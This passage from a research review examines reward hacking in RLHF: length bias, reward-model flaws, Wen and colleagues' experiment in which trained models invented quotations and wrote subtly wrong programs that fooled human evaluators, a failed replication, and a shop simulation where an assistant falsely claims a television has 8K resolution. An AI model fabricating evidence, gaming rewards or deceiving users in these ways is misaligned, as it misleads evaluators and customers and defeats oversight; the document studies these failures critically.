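Rafailov and colleagues also asked how much of the implicit reward length could account for. For each model size and training checkpoint, they sampled summaries $y^{(i)}$ from the policy and fitted the regression

$$\log \frac{\pi(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)})} = \gamma\,|y^{(i)}| + \varepsilon^{(i)}$$

The R² of this regression is the share of the variation in implicit reward that length explains. It was higher for the 1B model than for the two larger ones, and higher at every size when the KL budget was small. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity, whether from few parameters or a small KL budget, relies more on simple features such as length. A larger model with a larger budget can also learn more difficult features.

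The hypothesis is plausible, but the regression is an indirect test of it. R² is a share of variance, so it can fall because other features matter more, even if each extra token adds as much implicit reward as before. The sampling is also a problem. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and on text drawn from the policy itself each token adds zero or more on average, because the average at each step is a KL divergence. Longer summaries will therefore tend to have a higher implicit reward even if nothing in the preference data favoured length.

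The same arithmetic affects a related finding by Park and colleagues. Implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policy's own answers. They interpret this contrast as extrapolation beyond the data. They may be right, but some difference in this direction would appear even without extrapolation.

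Taken at face value, the regressions give mixed support to the length-centred account. Among the model sizes, the 1B model relied most on length and also overoptimized most. But length explained less of the reward in runs with wide KL budgets, where the win rate fell.

### Other possible causes of the decline

Rafailov and colleagues offer one explanation for the decline that doesn't involve length, which is that a preference dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible responses and many different policies fit it equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the data contain two comparisons, one in which people preferred the first response to the second and one in which they preferred the second to the first. If the first two responses were equally likely before training, the loss is lowest when they stay equally likely. A policy can meet that condition by giving each of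 them half the probability, or by giving nearly all the probability to the third response, which nobody has judged.

A length penalty wouldn't fix this. It would change the required ratio between the first two responses if their lengths differed, but it would add no information about the third. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a toy decision tree with a single preference and confirmed that the problem can arise in practice. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths that were absent from the data.

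On this explanation, the decline may come from the policy drifting toward text that no one has evaluated, without exploiting any particular feature. The policies could instead have exploited another surface feature, such as a confident tone or a stock way of opening a summary. The study didn't examine the content of the declining summaries closely enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Reward model errors at equal length

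Researchers can also look for features other than length by giving reward models pairs of answers that differ in a known way. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built 1,203 such pairs, each with a sound answer and a flawed one. For 784 of them, two attorneys wrote or revised questions on law, policy and compliance, along with good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to introduce one specific flaw while keeping the length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results. The flawed answers were on average 1.01 times as long as the good ones.

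Eight open reward models preferred the sound answer in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, which include 419 general-purpose pairs from an existing benchmark. They did worst on some specific flaws. When GPT-5-mini had removed appropriate caveats from a legal answer, one reward model preferred the sound version only 21% of the time and another 40%. Length can't explain such failures. Since GPT-5-mini wrote all the flawed professional answers, the reward models may have been responding to its style as well as to the missing caveats.

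Liu and colleagues edited the reward models directly to find out what affected their scores. These models turn each answer into a vector $h$ and compute the reward as $w^{\top}h$, where $w$ is a fixed vector of weights. For each kind of flaw, the team took the training pairs that the reward model got wrong and averaged the difference between the flawed and sound answers' vectors. They then removed the component of $w$ along this "hacking direction", so that the reward no longer depended on it.

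They also estimated a style direction, by comparing the vectors of the longest and shortest quarters of a set of sound answers. It captures length and the features that go with it, such as elaboration and more complex vocabulary. This allowed them to split each hacking direction into a style part and a remainder. On the flaws they had targeted, the reward models started with 62.01% correct preferences on average, and the edits changed this as follows:

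| Direction removed from the reward model | Change in correct preferences (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Style direction only | −0.81 |
| Remainder only | +5.32 |
| Whole hacking direction, undivided | +16.67 |

Removing style alone had no benefit on average, although the effect ranged from −15.36 to +8.58 points between reward models. The large improvement came from removing the undivided direction, which combines the style part and the remainder. Liu and colleagues infer that reward hacking arises from directions that interact, but additive effects could also produce these results. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the contributions of the two parts add up, but accuracy changes only when the flawed answer no longer scores higher. If it leads by one point, half of it due to style and half to something else, removing either half leaves the preference wrong, while removing both eliminates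 the lead.

Even on this simpler reading, the result is a problem for corrections that target only length or style, because many of the errors seem to have more than one source, and correcting one may leave the reward model's choice unchanged. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on the edited reward models, so it is unknown whether the improvement would persist under optimization.

### Lower length correlation, similar errors

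A reward model's scores can become less correlated with length without the model getting better at recognizing correct answers. RM-Bench, a benchmark of about 1,330 prompts, can test the two separately. As *AdaJudge* (2026) describes it, each prompt comes with three correct or otherwise preferable responses and three worse ones, in matching styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting. Comparing every good response with every bad one gives nine pairs, which are divided into Hard (the good response has the simpler style), Normal (the styles match), and Easy (the good response has the more elaborate style). A reward model that always scored the more elaborate response higher would get 0% on Hard and 100% on Easy, while one that ignored style would do equally well on both.

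*RM-Bench* (2024) reports that, among nearly 40 reward models, even the best at the time did little or no better than random guessing on its Hard setting, where style favours the wrong answer. Some newer models do better. The eight reward models in the HARVE experiments averaged between 44% and 69% on Hard before any editing, but seven of them chose the right answer less than a third of the time on the Hard chat questions.

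Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, tried to reduce such biases without naming them in advance. Their reward is a sum of many factors, none of which can be negative. Each factor has a strength in the particular answer and a weight that is the same for all answers, and the training favours solutions in which most strengths and weights are close to zero. The hope is that factors with only an accidental link to human preferences will lose their weight. The following results are for a small reward model, based on Gemma-2B and trained on 40,000 comparisons:

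| | Hard | Normal | Easy | Length–reward correlation on Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 33.6% | 61.7% | 76.4% | 0.488 |
| Bayesian non-negative reward model | 36.3% | 62.1% | 82.9% | 0.123 |

The correlation with length fell by three quarters, but accuracy on Hard rose by only 2.7 points and stayed well below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on Easy rose by more, so the gap between Easy and Hard widened from 42.8 to 46.6 points. By this measure, the new model relied on style at least as much as the old one. The good and bad responses in these pairs still differ in detail and formatting, and the model may have used those features instead of length. Its 62% accuracy on Normal suggests that it is also weak at judging content.

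### Policies trained on a debiased reward

Duan and colleagues also used their method to train policies, and theirs is one of the few recent studies to combine a debiased reward with tests of correctness. They used the method to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained two Llama policies against that model with PPO on 20,000 prompts, and tested both policies on eight benchmarks with known answers or automatic checks.

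Both policies improved on five benchmarks. The one based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got slightly worse on three others, including school mathematics (from 83.93% to 82.49%), and the other policy lost almost 12 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The Llama policy's largest gain was on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where accuracy rose from 32.64% to 71.99%. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to teach a model that many new facts, so much of this gain may come from giving answers in a form that the test accepts.

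Duan and colleagues report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points, but the starting averages behind these figures do not match the individual scores in the same table. Recalculated from those scores, the gains are about 7.5 points for one policy and 0.2 for the other. The evidence of a general improvement therefore comes from a single policy and depends heavily on TriviaQA.

In a separate best-of-N test, a gold reward model's scores fell under strong selection with a standard reward model but not with the new one. This is encouraging evidence about overoptimization, but the gold standard was itself a reward model. The benchmarks mostly require a short answer, a choice between options or working code, so they would not reveal whether a policy had started to support its longer answers with invented evidence. Open-ended factual questions, like those in the length-penalty experiment by Lamparth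 and colleagues, come closer to testing this.

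## An experiment in which training made wrong answers more convincing

To test whether a policy supports its wrong answers with invented evidence, researchers need human readers as well as an answer key, because such evidence only works if readers believe it. Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) trained language models on two tasks with known answers and paid people to judge the outputs from before and after training. The trained models were right about as often as before, but the evaluators approved their outputs more often and accepted many more of the wrong ones.

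Wen and colleagues call this unintended sophistry, or U-Sophistry, meaning that a model becomes better at convincing people of wrong answers although no one trained it to mislead. Earlier experiments had mostly produced misleading models on purpose. Researchers had told a model to deceive its readers, fine-tuned one to write vulnerable code when a trigger appeared in the prompt, or used rewards designed to invite bad behavior. Those experiments show that models can be made to mislead, but not whether ordinary training would have that effect. Wen and colleagues classify the lengthy answers that Singhal and colleagues studied as unintended but not misleading, and therefore distinct from U-Sophistry.

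### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task comes from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Three to five people working without a time limit determined the correct option for each question. Wen's team kept two of the four options, the correct one and the wrong one that received the most votes. The model chooses an option and argues for it. Only the choice determines whether the answer is correct, so a random guess is right half the time.

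The programming task uses difficult algorithmic problems from the APPS collection. The model writes its programs in Python, and a program is correct only if it passes every available test.

The team fine-tuned two small open models: Llama-2-7B for reading, on 531 answers with arguments from an earlier study of debate, and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, on 2,148 reference solutions. These fine-tuned versions are the initial models in the comparisons below. The team then trained them further with PPO, the reading model on 8,525 questions and the programming model on 2,165 problems.

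### Three training rewards

The team trained the reading model in two separate runs with different reward models. The task-specific reward model learned from verdicts that people gave, with no time limit, on answers and arguments written by humans or GPT-4. The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena. It is closer to ordinary practice because developers widely use such comparisons, and they were not collected for this task.

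For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the team instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, meaning the two that the initial model's programs passed most often. The team later found a correlation of 0.59 between this rule and the evaluators' verdicts. The correlation was 0.63 between two evaluators, and 0.49 between the evaluators and the full set of tests. The two-test rule therefore predicted an evaluator's verdict nearly as well as another evaluator did, and better than the program's actual correctness did.

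The team had designed the rule to imitate the evaluators, so a policy that exploits the rule will probably exploit the evaluators too. The same thing happened with the general reward model, which is more surprising.

### The human evaluation

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. They could write their own tests and run the program, but the interface blocked copying so that they couldn't ask ChatGPT about the code.

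The team originally hired 45 readers and 20 programmers. After a training phase, they dropped the weakest, including readers who agreed with every argument and programmers who handed in answers that looked like ChatGPT's. The remaining evaluators judged both models' outputs on 250 questions per task. They didn't know which model had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice.

Evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as a rejection. For programs, evaluators who gave a verdict with full confidence earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong. At 75% confidence they earned $4 or $2, and answering "unsure" earned them $2. An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty and only $2 from admitting doubt.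 The team wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as real probabilities. The counts of approvals and rejections are more dependable.

### Approval, errors and false positives

The evaluation error is the share of all outputs that the evaluators misjudged in either direction. Changes are in percentage points.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
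|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Change in correctness | nearly flat | −1.8 | nearly flat |
| Evaluation error before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

On the reading task, the evaluators already misjudged about two in five answers before the model was trained. After it was trained with the task-specific reward, they did worse than chance.

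Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rate only on questions that both models got wrong. Otherwise, the rate could have risen just because training corrected the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones, even if no individual answer became more misleading. The restriction is especially useful in the reading task, where each question has only two options. When both models were wrong, they had chosen the same option, so the evaluators were judging two arguments for the same wrong answer. In the task-specific setup, the evaluators accepted 41% of the initial model's arguments and 65% of the trained model's.

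The false positive rates come from fairly small samples. The sampling plan implies roughly 100 questions per setup on which both models were wrong, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of about seven points. The two reading setups also show the noise, since they share an initial model but its measured false positive rate was 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other. The increases of 18 to 24 points are well beyond this noise, but the differences between the three setups may be mostly due to chance.

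Because the evaluators judged whether an output was correct, and not which of two outputs they preferred, approval and correctness are in the same units here. This makes it possible to calculate how much of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. Let $A$, $C$ and $E$ be the shares of all outputs that were approved, correct and misjudged, and let $F$ be the share that was both wrong and approved. Approved outputs are either right or wrong, and misjudged outputs are either approved wrong ones or rejected right ones. It follows that $A + E = 2F + C$, and therefore

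$$\Delta F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\Delta A + \Delta E - \Delta C)$$

With the general reward, this gives (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2 = 9.3 points, so wrong answers account for nearly all of the 9.4-point rise in approval. For programming, if correctness didn't change, the estimate is 14.4 points, against a total rise of 14.3. With the task-specific reward, approved wrong answers rose by about 10.8 points, more than the total rise of 6.0, so approval of right answers must have fallen. A small rise in correctness would lower each estimate by half the amount of that rise. The paper doesn't include this calculation, but its figures imply that almost none of the extra approval went to correct outputs.

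After training, readers also accepted wrong answers with full confidence more often, while student programmers mostly accepted wrong programs with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that these programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

### Arguments for wrong answers

The team read the arguments alongside the evaluators' comments to find out what had changed. The initial model already invented evidence, but its inventions were sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer. Evaluators found the model's inventions more convincing after PPO training.

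One example is a question about open-access journals, which anyone can read for free, and what would follow from redirecting funds. The correct option is that the publications would improve overall, but both models chose the option that publishers would get more money. The initial model gave only general reasons. The trained model added two long passages marked as quotations, with researchers' names, dates and amounts, such as $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. The evaluator agreed with the trained model and wrote that "statement and statistics in the article" supported the answer. Wen and colleagues present these statistics as fabricated. Even genuine figures of this kind would not have supported the answer, because they concern national economies, not publishers' income.

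Other arguments relied on real but selective quotations. One question was whether the Belphins, who govern Earth in a science fiction story, are robots or an alien race. They are robots, but both models answered that they are an alien race. The initial model quoted a line about everybody being happy, and the evaluator objected that it didn't support the answer. The trained model quoted the line "We come from beyond the stars", and the evaluator accepted the argument. Looking up such a quotation doesn't expose the mistake, because the words are in the story.

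The trained model was also more consistent. When the initial model defended a wrong option, it sometimes ended up arguing for the other one, which alerted the evaluators. In an example about a survey of librarians, it chose the wrong option and then explained at some length why the other was right. The trained model chose the same wrong option but didn't argue directly for the other.

The trained model's logical errors were also harder to spot. One question was how hybrid open-access journals differ from fully open-access ones. The correct answer is that hybrid journals still charge readers for some content. Both models chose the option in which hybrid journals follow "green" practices and full ones follow "gold" practices. The initial model wrote that hybrid journals mix the two, and the evaluator pointed out that a mixture can't be the difference. The trained model argued that hybrid journals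 are green because they let authors pay for open access, and that full journals are gold because they only let authors pay for open access. It therefore used payment by authors as evidence for both labels. It also left out the paywalled articles, which the initial model had mentioned and which point to the correct option. The evaluator found the logic reasonable and accepted the answer at 75% confidence, though it noted that the terms were undefined.

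### Programs that passed the evaluators' tests

In one of the programming examples, a clerk sells cinema tickets for 25 rubles each. Each person in the queue has a single note of 25, 50 or 100 rubles. The clerk starts with no money and must serve people in order. The program has to print whether he can give everyone the right change.

The initial model's program looked back one and two places in the queue. The evaluator thought this would cause an out-of-range error near the start of the list and rejected the program. (In Python, those lines would not crash, because a negative position counts from the end of the list. The program would read the wrong person's note instead.) The trained model's program contained nothing as suspicious. It kept a count of the clerk's 25-ruble notes and passed all five tests the evaluator tried.

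The trained model's program still fails on a queue of two people in which the first pays with 25 rubles and the second with 100. The clerk owes the second person 75 rubles and has only 25, so the answer is no. The program confirms that the clerk has at least one 25-ruble note, deducts one, finds no earlier customer to check and prints "YES". The initial model's program gives the right answer for this queue, although it fails on others. The evaluator happened not to try this queue, the one short test that would have shown the difference.

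Wen and colleagues report that the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests in training. The initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, and evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on tests. In a problem about sums in an array, the initial model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but the evaluator soon found its mistake in a short, clearly named function. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but all of the evaluator's.

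The standard of correctness is arguably too strict, because a program that fails one test out of 34 counts as wrong, just like a program that fails them all. If the trained model's wrong programs came closer to working, they would deserve some of the additional approval. The four examples with printed pass rates don't settle this, since the trained model's program passed more of the official tests in two and fewer in the other two. An average over all the wrong programs would help, but the paper doesn't give one.

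### Length and style in the two tasks

The programming reward depended only on two tests, not on length or style. If anything, training put some pressure on the model to write shorter programs. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the training code limited programs to 384 tokens, and they suggest that this may have encouraged the model to write denser code. The limit might therefore explain part of the loss of readability.

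Training changed the style of the wrong programs by making them harder to read. People may reward bold text or a confident tone because they like it, but probably nobody approved a program because of its tangled branches. The branches made the error harder to find, and a regression that treated complexity as a matter of taste would not account for this.

For the reading results, Wen and colleagues neither matched arguments by length nor adjusted for it, and they don't report how long the arguments were before or after training. Training with the general reward model could plausibly have made arguments longer, because that model learned from Chatbot Arena votes, and length affected those votes more than any formatting feature did.

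In the printed examples, the trained model's arguments are sometimes shorter than the initial model's and sometimes longer. For the question about hybrid journals, the trained model's argument has about 66 words and the initial model's about 107. For the question about how robots feel toward humans, the trained model's has about 54 words, mostly a quotation from the story, and the initial model's about 105. In both cases the evaluator rejected the longer argument and accepted the shorter one. But the argument with the statistics on open access is clearly longer than the one it replaced. The team picked these examples to illustrate other points, so they don't indicate the average length, but they do show that a wrong argument can become more convincing while it gets shorter.

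Length could also have affected the reading results through the time limit. Few people can read a 5,000-token passage in three minutes, so the evaluators had to search it for relevant parts, and a longer argument would have left them less time to search. They could have made more errors even if the argument was no more persuasive.

A general preference for longer answers doesn't explain the figures well, because it should have raised approval of right answers too. The share of answers that were both right and approved stayed flat with the general reward and fell with the task-specific one. Length might still have helped wrong answers in particular, for instance by making weak evidence look thorough. Whenever both models were wrong, they argued for the same option, so one could test this by comparing the false positive rates for pairs of arguments of similar length. Until someone does, the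 programming task provides better evidence of exploitation that doesn't depend on length.

### Checks on the result

To check whether a few gullible evaluators had produced the increase in errors, Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's error rate on the two models. With the task-specific reward, 71% of evaluators had a higher error rate on the trained model, compared with 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. Paired t-tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming result is just under the usual 0.05 threshold, which is unsurprising with ten evaluators. These tests account for variation between evaluators but not between training runs, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs with different random seeds.

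In programming, the evaluators do not seem to have made less effort with the trained model's outputs. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. The reading task is less informative because they used the full three minutes for both models, so the time limit would have hidden any difference in how long they wanted to spend.

The most useful check was a further set of training runs that rewarded correctness itself. In the reading task, the model was rewarded only for choosing the right option, and in programming only for passing all the tests. Evaluators then judged the outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. The false positive rate rose much less than with the original rewards. PPO by itself therefore doesn't seem to make wrong outputs this convincing.

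The programming comparison is fairly clean because the main change was to base the reward on all the tests instead of two. It suggests that the incomplete reward caused most of the effect. The reading comparison is harder to interpret because the new reward ignored the argument, so training didn't encourage the model to argue well. Evaluators often chose "not sure", which counted as a rejection. The run therefore doesn't show what would happen with a reward based on accurate judgments of the arguments.

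Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the evaluators' ability and asked them only whether an output was correct. Experts, or evaluators given more time or told to check each claim separately, might have caught more of the errors. The false positive rates may therefore not hold for other evaluators or conditions.

### An attempt to detect the wrong programs automatically

If people can't recognize the wrong outputs, a signal inside the model might help. The team tested this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Other researchers had used a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model they had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appears in the prompt. That probe separated the flawed programs from the others almost perfectly, scoring 99.3% on AUROC, a measure where guessing gives 50%. On the model trained with the two-test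 reward, a similar probe did little better than guessing, even after the team trained a small neural network for the purpose and tried many settings.

Wen and colleagues conclude that detection methods that work on deliberately misleading models may fail on models that become misleading by accident. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent has learned two distinct behaviors, which a probe can tell apart. Training on two simple tests gives a policy no comparable reason to distinguish a correct program from one that handles only small inputs, because both earn the same reward. The policy can mislead evaluators without representing its output as wrong, and a probe for deception would then have no such representation to detect.

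All these results depend on one training pipeline. Chandna and colleagues later examined its code and found that it had drastically shortened the stories in the reading task. After correcting this and other problems, they failed to replicate the general-reward result.

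## The failed replication of that experiment and the authors' reply

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wanted to build on the experiment by Wen and colleagues by replacing the human feedback with AI feedback. When they ran the published code, they found problems that they thought explained much of the result. They published their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, on the forum LessWrong on December 1, 2025, and a version also appeared among the ICLR 2026 blog posts.

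Chandna and his coauthors began with the reading task and the general reward model, which was trained on Chatbot Arena comparisons. At first they got the same result as Wen's team, with reward rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. But each trained model chose the same letter in about 98% of its answers, A for some models and B for others. The starting checkpoint (the saved model from before PPO, which came with the code) already answered "B" 88.5% of the time, which Wen's team hadn't known. A model that decides by reading the story should not favor one letter so heavily, so Chandna's team checked what text the model was given.

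### The missing text

The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them off after 482. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama-2-7B accepts at most 4,096 tokens, but the code's limit was 8.5 times lower. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one was enough to settle the answer unambiguously. GPT-4o classified the shortened story as insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. These classifications are reasonably credible because GPT-4o answered over 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories. But "unambiguously" is a strict standard, and some of the shortened stories may still have contained useful hints.

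If these figures are about right, accuracy had little room to improve. A policy that answered every answerable training question correctly and guessed on the rest would score

$$0.114 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.886 \approx 0.56$$

Flat accuracy on the reading task is therefore weak evidence that preference training favors persuasion over correctness. Accuracy probably had some room to improve, because it rose when Wen's team rewarded correctness directly, assuming that run used the same shortened stories.

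The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, but no part of the story. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the story, using human verdicts. Such a model can at best estimate how likely an answer is to be correct from how the argument reads. It has to give the same score to a real quotation and to an invented one that sounds equally apt.

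This setup pushes a policy toward guessing and inventing support. The policy usually can't work out the right option, and the reward model usually can't detect whether it has, so always choosing the same letter lowers its reward very little. The policy can still improve its argument, for instance by adding specific quotations and avoiding contradictions. Having read only the first tenth of the story, it can't quote the rest, but it can invent quotations that the reward model has no means of penalizing. Chandna and colleagues conclude that the setup resembles earlier experiments that deliberately produced misleading models more than it resembles ordinary RLHF.

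They also object that the paper never mentions the missing information. This is slightly unfair, because an appendix table by Wen and colleagues omits the story from the reward models' inputs. But it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy did see the opening. A reader could easily have taken both omissions for shorthand, and the table doesn't show the 482-token limit.

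### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then trained a policy with the full story available to both the policy and the reward model. This required a longer context, so they switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts 128,000 tokens. They also had the policy write out its reasoning before choosing an option (chain-of-thought), whereas the original policy had to answer first and then justify its answer.

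This time reward and accuracy rose together. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to 50%. (An appendix gives 36% to 70% instead. Guessing would yield 50%, so the lower starting figure probably includes responses that hit the token limit before reaching an answer, a problem the team noticed early in training.) The policy also chose the two letters about equally often.

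The prompt for the new policy asked for an assertive tone, a focus on "clarity and persuasiveness", and no more than 300 words, but accuracy still rose. This may be because finding the right answer is the easiest way to argue well for a policy that can read the story.

Besides changing the amount of text, the corrected run used Llama 3.1, a stronger model than Llama 2. The reward model also had new instructions, adapted from an earlier study of debate, that explicitly included judging whether the answer was correct. The instructions describe a system that marks a quotation as verified if its exact words appear in the story. Under these instructions, the reward model should not trust unverified quotations. If this system was active during training, it directly blocked one of the main methods of exploitation. A typical general reward model has no such help, so the corrected pipeline may favor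 accuracy more than ordinary practice does.

### The run with the text cut again

To isolate the effect of the text, the team repeated the new run with the old restrictions. The policy again saw only shortened stories and the reward model saw none, but the newer model and the new prompts stayed in place. Together with the earlier runs, this gives three of the four possible combinations:

| | Shortened stories for the policy, none for the reward model | Full stories for both |
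|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, answer before argument | Reward rose, accuracy fell slightly | Not run |
| Llama 3.1, reasoning before answer | Accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern did not return | Reward rose, accuracy reached about 72% |

The bottom row shows that the missing text greatly affects accuracy, but not that it alone caused the original result. In their summary, Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking in the simulated results entirely to the missing information, but their ablation contradicts this. When they withheld the information again, the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Something else must have contributed, such as the older model, the answer-first format or the old instructions for the reward model.

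They didn't test these changes separately. They argue that the original result is fragile whichever change was responsible, because it disappears either with a newer model or with fairly small changes to the prompts. That is a sensible objection to treating the result as typical of RLHF. The quotation checker is another possible explanation. If it was still active in the ablation, the reward model could have detected invented quotations without seeing the story.

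The ablation also defines reward hacking narrowly, as training reward rising while accuracy falls. Wen's main claim, that approval rose without a matching improvement in correctness, doesn't depend on accuracy falling. If the reward in the ablation rose at all while accuracy stayed near chance, the policy was probably still earning reward for something other than right answers. Under the definitions used here, that could count as residual exploitation.

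Filling the empty cell in the table would be the most direct test, but the average story is too long for Llama 2. Chandna and colleagues think it very unlikely that Llama 2 would have exploited the reward to the same extent if it could have read the stories, because being truthful would have gained it so much. They may well be right, but their prediction is untested. Each of their runs took eight A100 processors about three days, and they could do only one run at a time, which partly explains why they did so few.

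### The limits of the rerun

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three setups and used no human evaluators, so the increases in the false positive rate, the strongest part of the original evidence, remain untested.

They argue that a policy has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, so if the first effect disappears, the second should too. This is plausible for the average answer but less certain for the wrong ones. Even after the corrected training, 28% of the answers were wrong, and some of them may have been more convincing than the wrong answers from before. For illustration, if the false positive rate had risen from 47% to 70%, as it did in the original experiment, approved wrong answers would have fallen from 24% of all outputs ($0.51 \times 0.47$) to about 20% ($0.28 \times 0.70$). The policy would have misled people less often overall, but its mistakes would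 have been harder to catch.

The critique also doesn't invalidate the human measurements. Wen's evaluators could read the passage, although only for three minutes, and they accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers. The critique challenges the explanation for this result, particularly whether ordinary training would produce such a model.

The team did not rerun the task-specific setup either. They see no reason why it would avoid the same problems, and its reward model was arguably at a greater disadvantage because it had to learn what a correct answer looks like but was never given a story.

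In a smaller check on the programming task, they added a marker to the end of each problem statement and applied the code's limit of 384 tokens. The marker was then missing in roughly 30% of cases (their summary says about 35%), so the policy often had to write a program without the full specification. They suggest that it may have written more complicated programs to cover conditions it couldn't see. This could have made the code harder to read, as could the limit on program length.

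These flaws are less serious than those in the reading task. Most of the problem statements were complete, and the reward came from running the program on two real tests, so the policy couldn't earn it just by sounding plausible. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect in programming. The run that Wen's team trained on all the tests supports their view, because it presumably had the same token limits but misled evaluators much less.

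### The authors' reply

The LessWrong post includes a reply from the original team. Wen and colleagues say that they deliberately built flaws into the reward models to simulate flawed supervision, but did not intend the policy to deceive people. They didn't prompt or fine-tune it to deceive, and they designed no reward function to elicit deception. They argue that an exploitable reward doesn't make a training pipeline an intentional attempt to produce bad behavior, since human preference models and automatic metrics are generally exploitable too.

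They also defend the setup as realistic. Popular reinforcement learning software, including the library they used, commonly shortens inputs, and many companies lack the computing power of the leading laboratories. Withholding the story from the reward model imitates the situation of people who don't have time to check a long source. Earlier research on supervising models more capable than their judges also gave the judges less information than the models.

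The point about evaluators is good, because people often judge summaries of reports they haven't read, and a reward model trained on their choices will reflect that. The comparison with earlier research is weaker. Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in the debate study had other help, such as an opposing argument or a tool that verified quotations, but the reward models in this experiment had neither.

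The reply also doesn't explain why the policy should lack the story. In the situation that worries researchers, the model has more information than the person judging it and could answer correctly, but it gets the same reward for a convincing wrong answer. In this experiment, the policy had almost as little information as the reward model. Other developers also shorten inputs, but that doesn't make this case typical, because a developer who noticed that most training questions were unanswerable would presumably fix the problem.

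Wen and colleagues now describe the work as a "model organism", a system built to show a particular problem so that researchers can study it. This description is reasonable, but it differs from their original paper, where they claimed that the behavior emerges from "standard, innocuous practices". In their reply, they acknowledge that intentionality is a spectrum and that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

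The experiment still shows that a policy can learn to exploit human evaluators when the training reward lacks the information needed to judge correctness. The programming task provides the best support for this. But the increases of 18 to 24 points in the false positive rate are not estimates of the effect of standard RLHF. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they question how much misleading behavior a normal pipeline produces as a result.

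### A policy that knows more than its evaluator

Neither team combined an informed policy with an uninformed evaluator. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a similar setup. They trained small Llama models to advise customers in a simulated shop. The assistant could see a table of three products' features, while the customer had to rely on what the assistant said. A larger Llama model played the customer and provided the training feedback by comparing pairs of conversations.

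This experiment measures true quality by what the customer buys. A customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys a product that lacks a required feature gets −1. Otherwise, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so someone who pays $1,250 when the cheapest suitable product costs $1,000 gets 0.8. The length of the assistant's answer isn't part of this measure.

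With feedback collected right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during PPO while utility fell sharply and ended below zero. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the trained assistant claimed that two of the three options had it when none did. A false claim like this can be as short as a true one, but the results don't show how much of the rise in satisfaction came from longer or more polished answers.

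Liang and colleagues explain the decline by comparing two ways of valuing a conversation. Let $U(s,z)$ be the expected utility when the world is in state $s$ and the conversation has left the customer in the state of mind $z$, which affects what the customer does next. Then, in simplified notation,

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

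The distribution $b$ describes what the customer believes about the world after the conversation, and $P$ is a prediction that doesn't depend on what the assistant said. Under foresight, the assistant can raise its reward by changing those beliefs, for example by falsely convincing the customer that the television has 8K resolution. Under hindsight, the same lie doesn't change $P$ and only makes a bad purchase more likely, which lowers the value.

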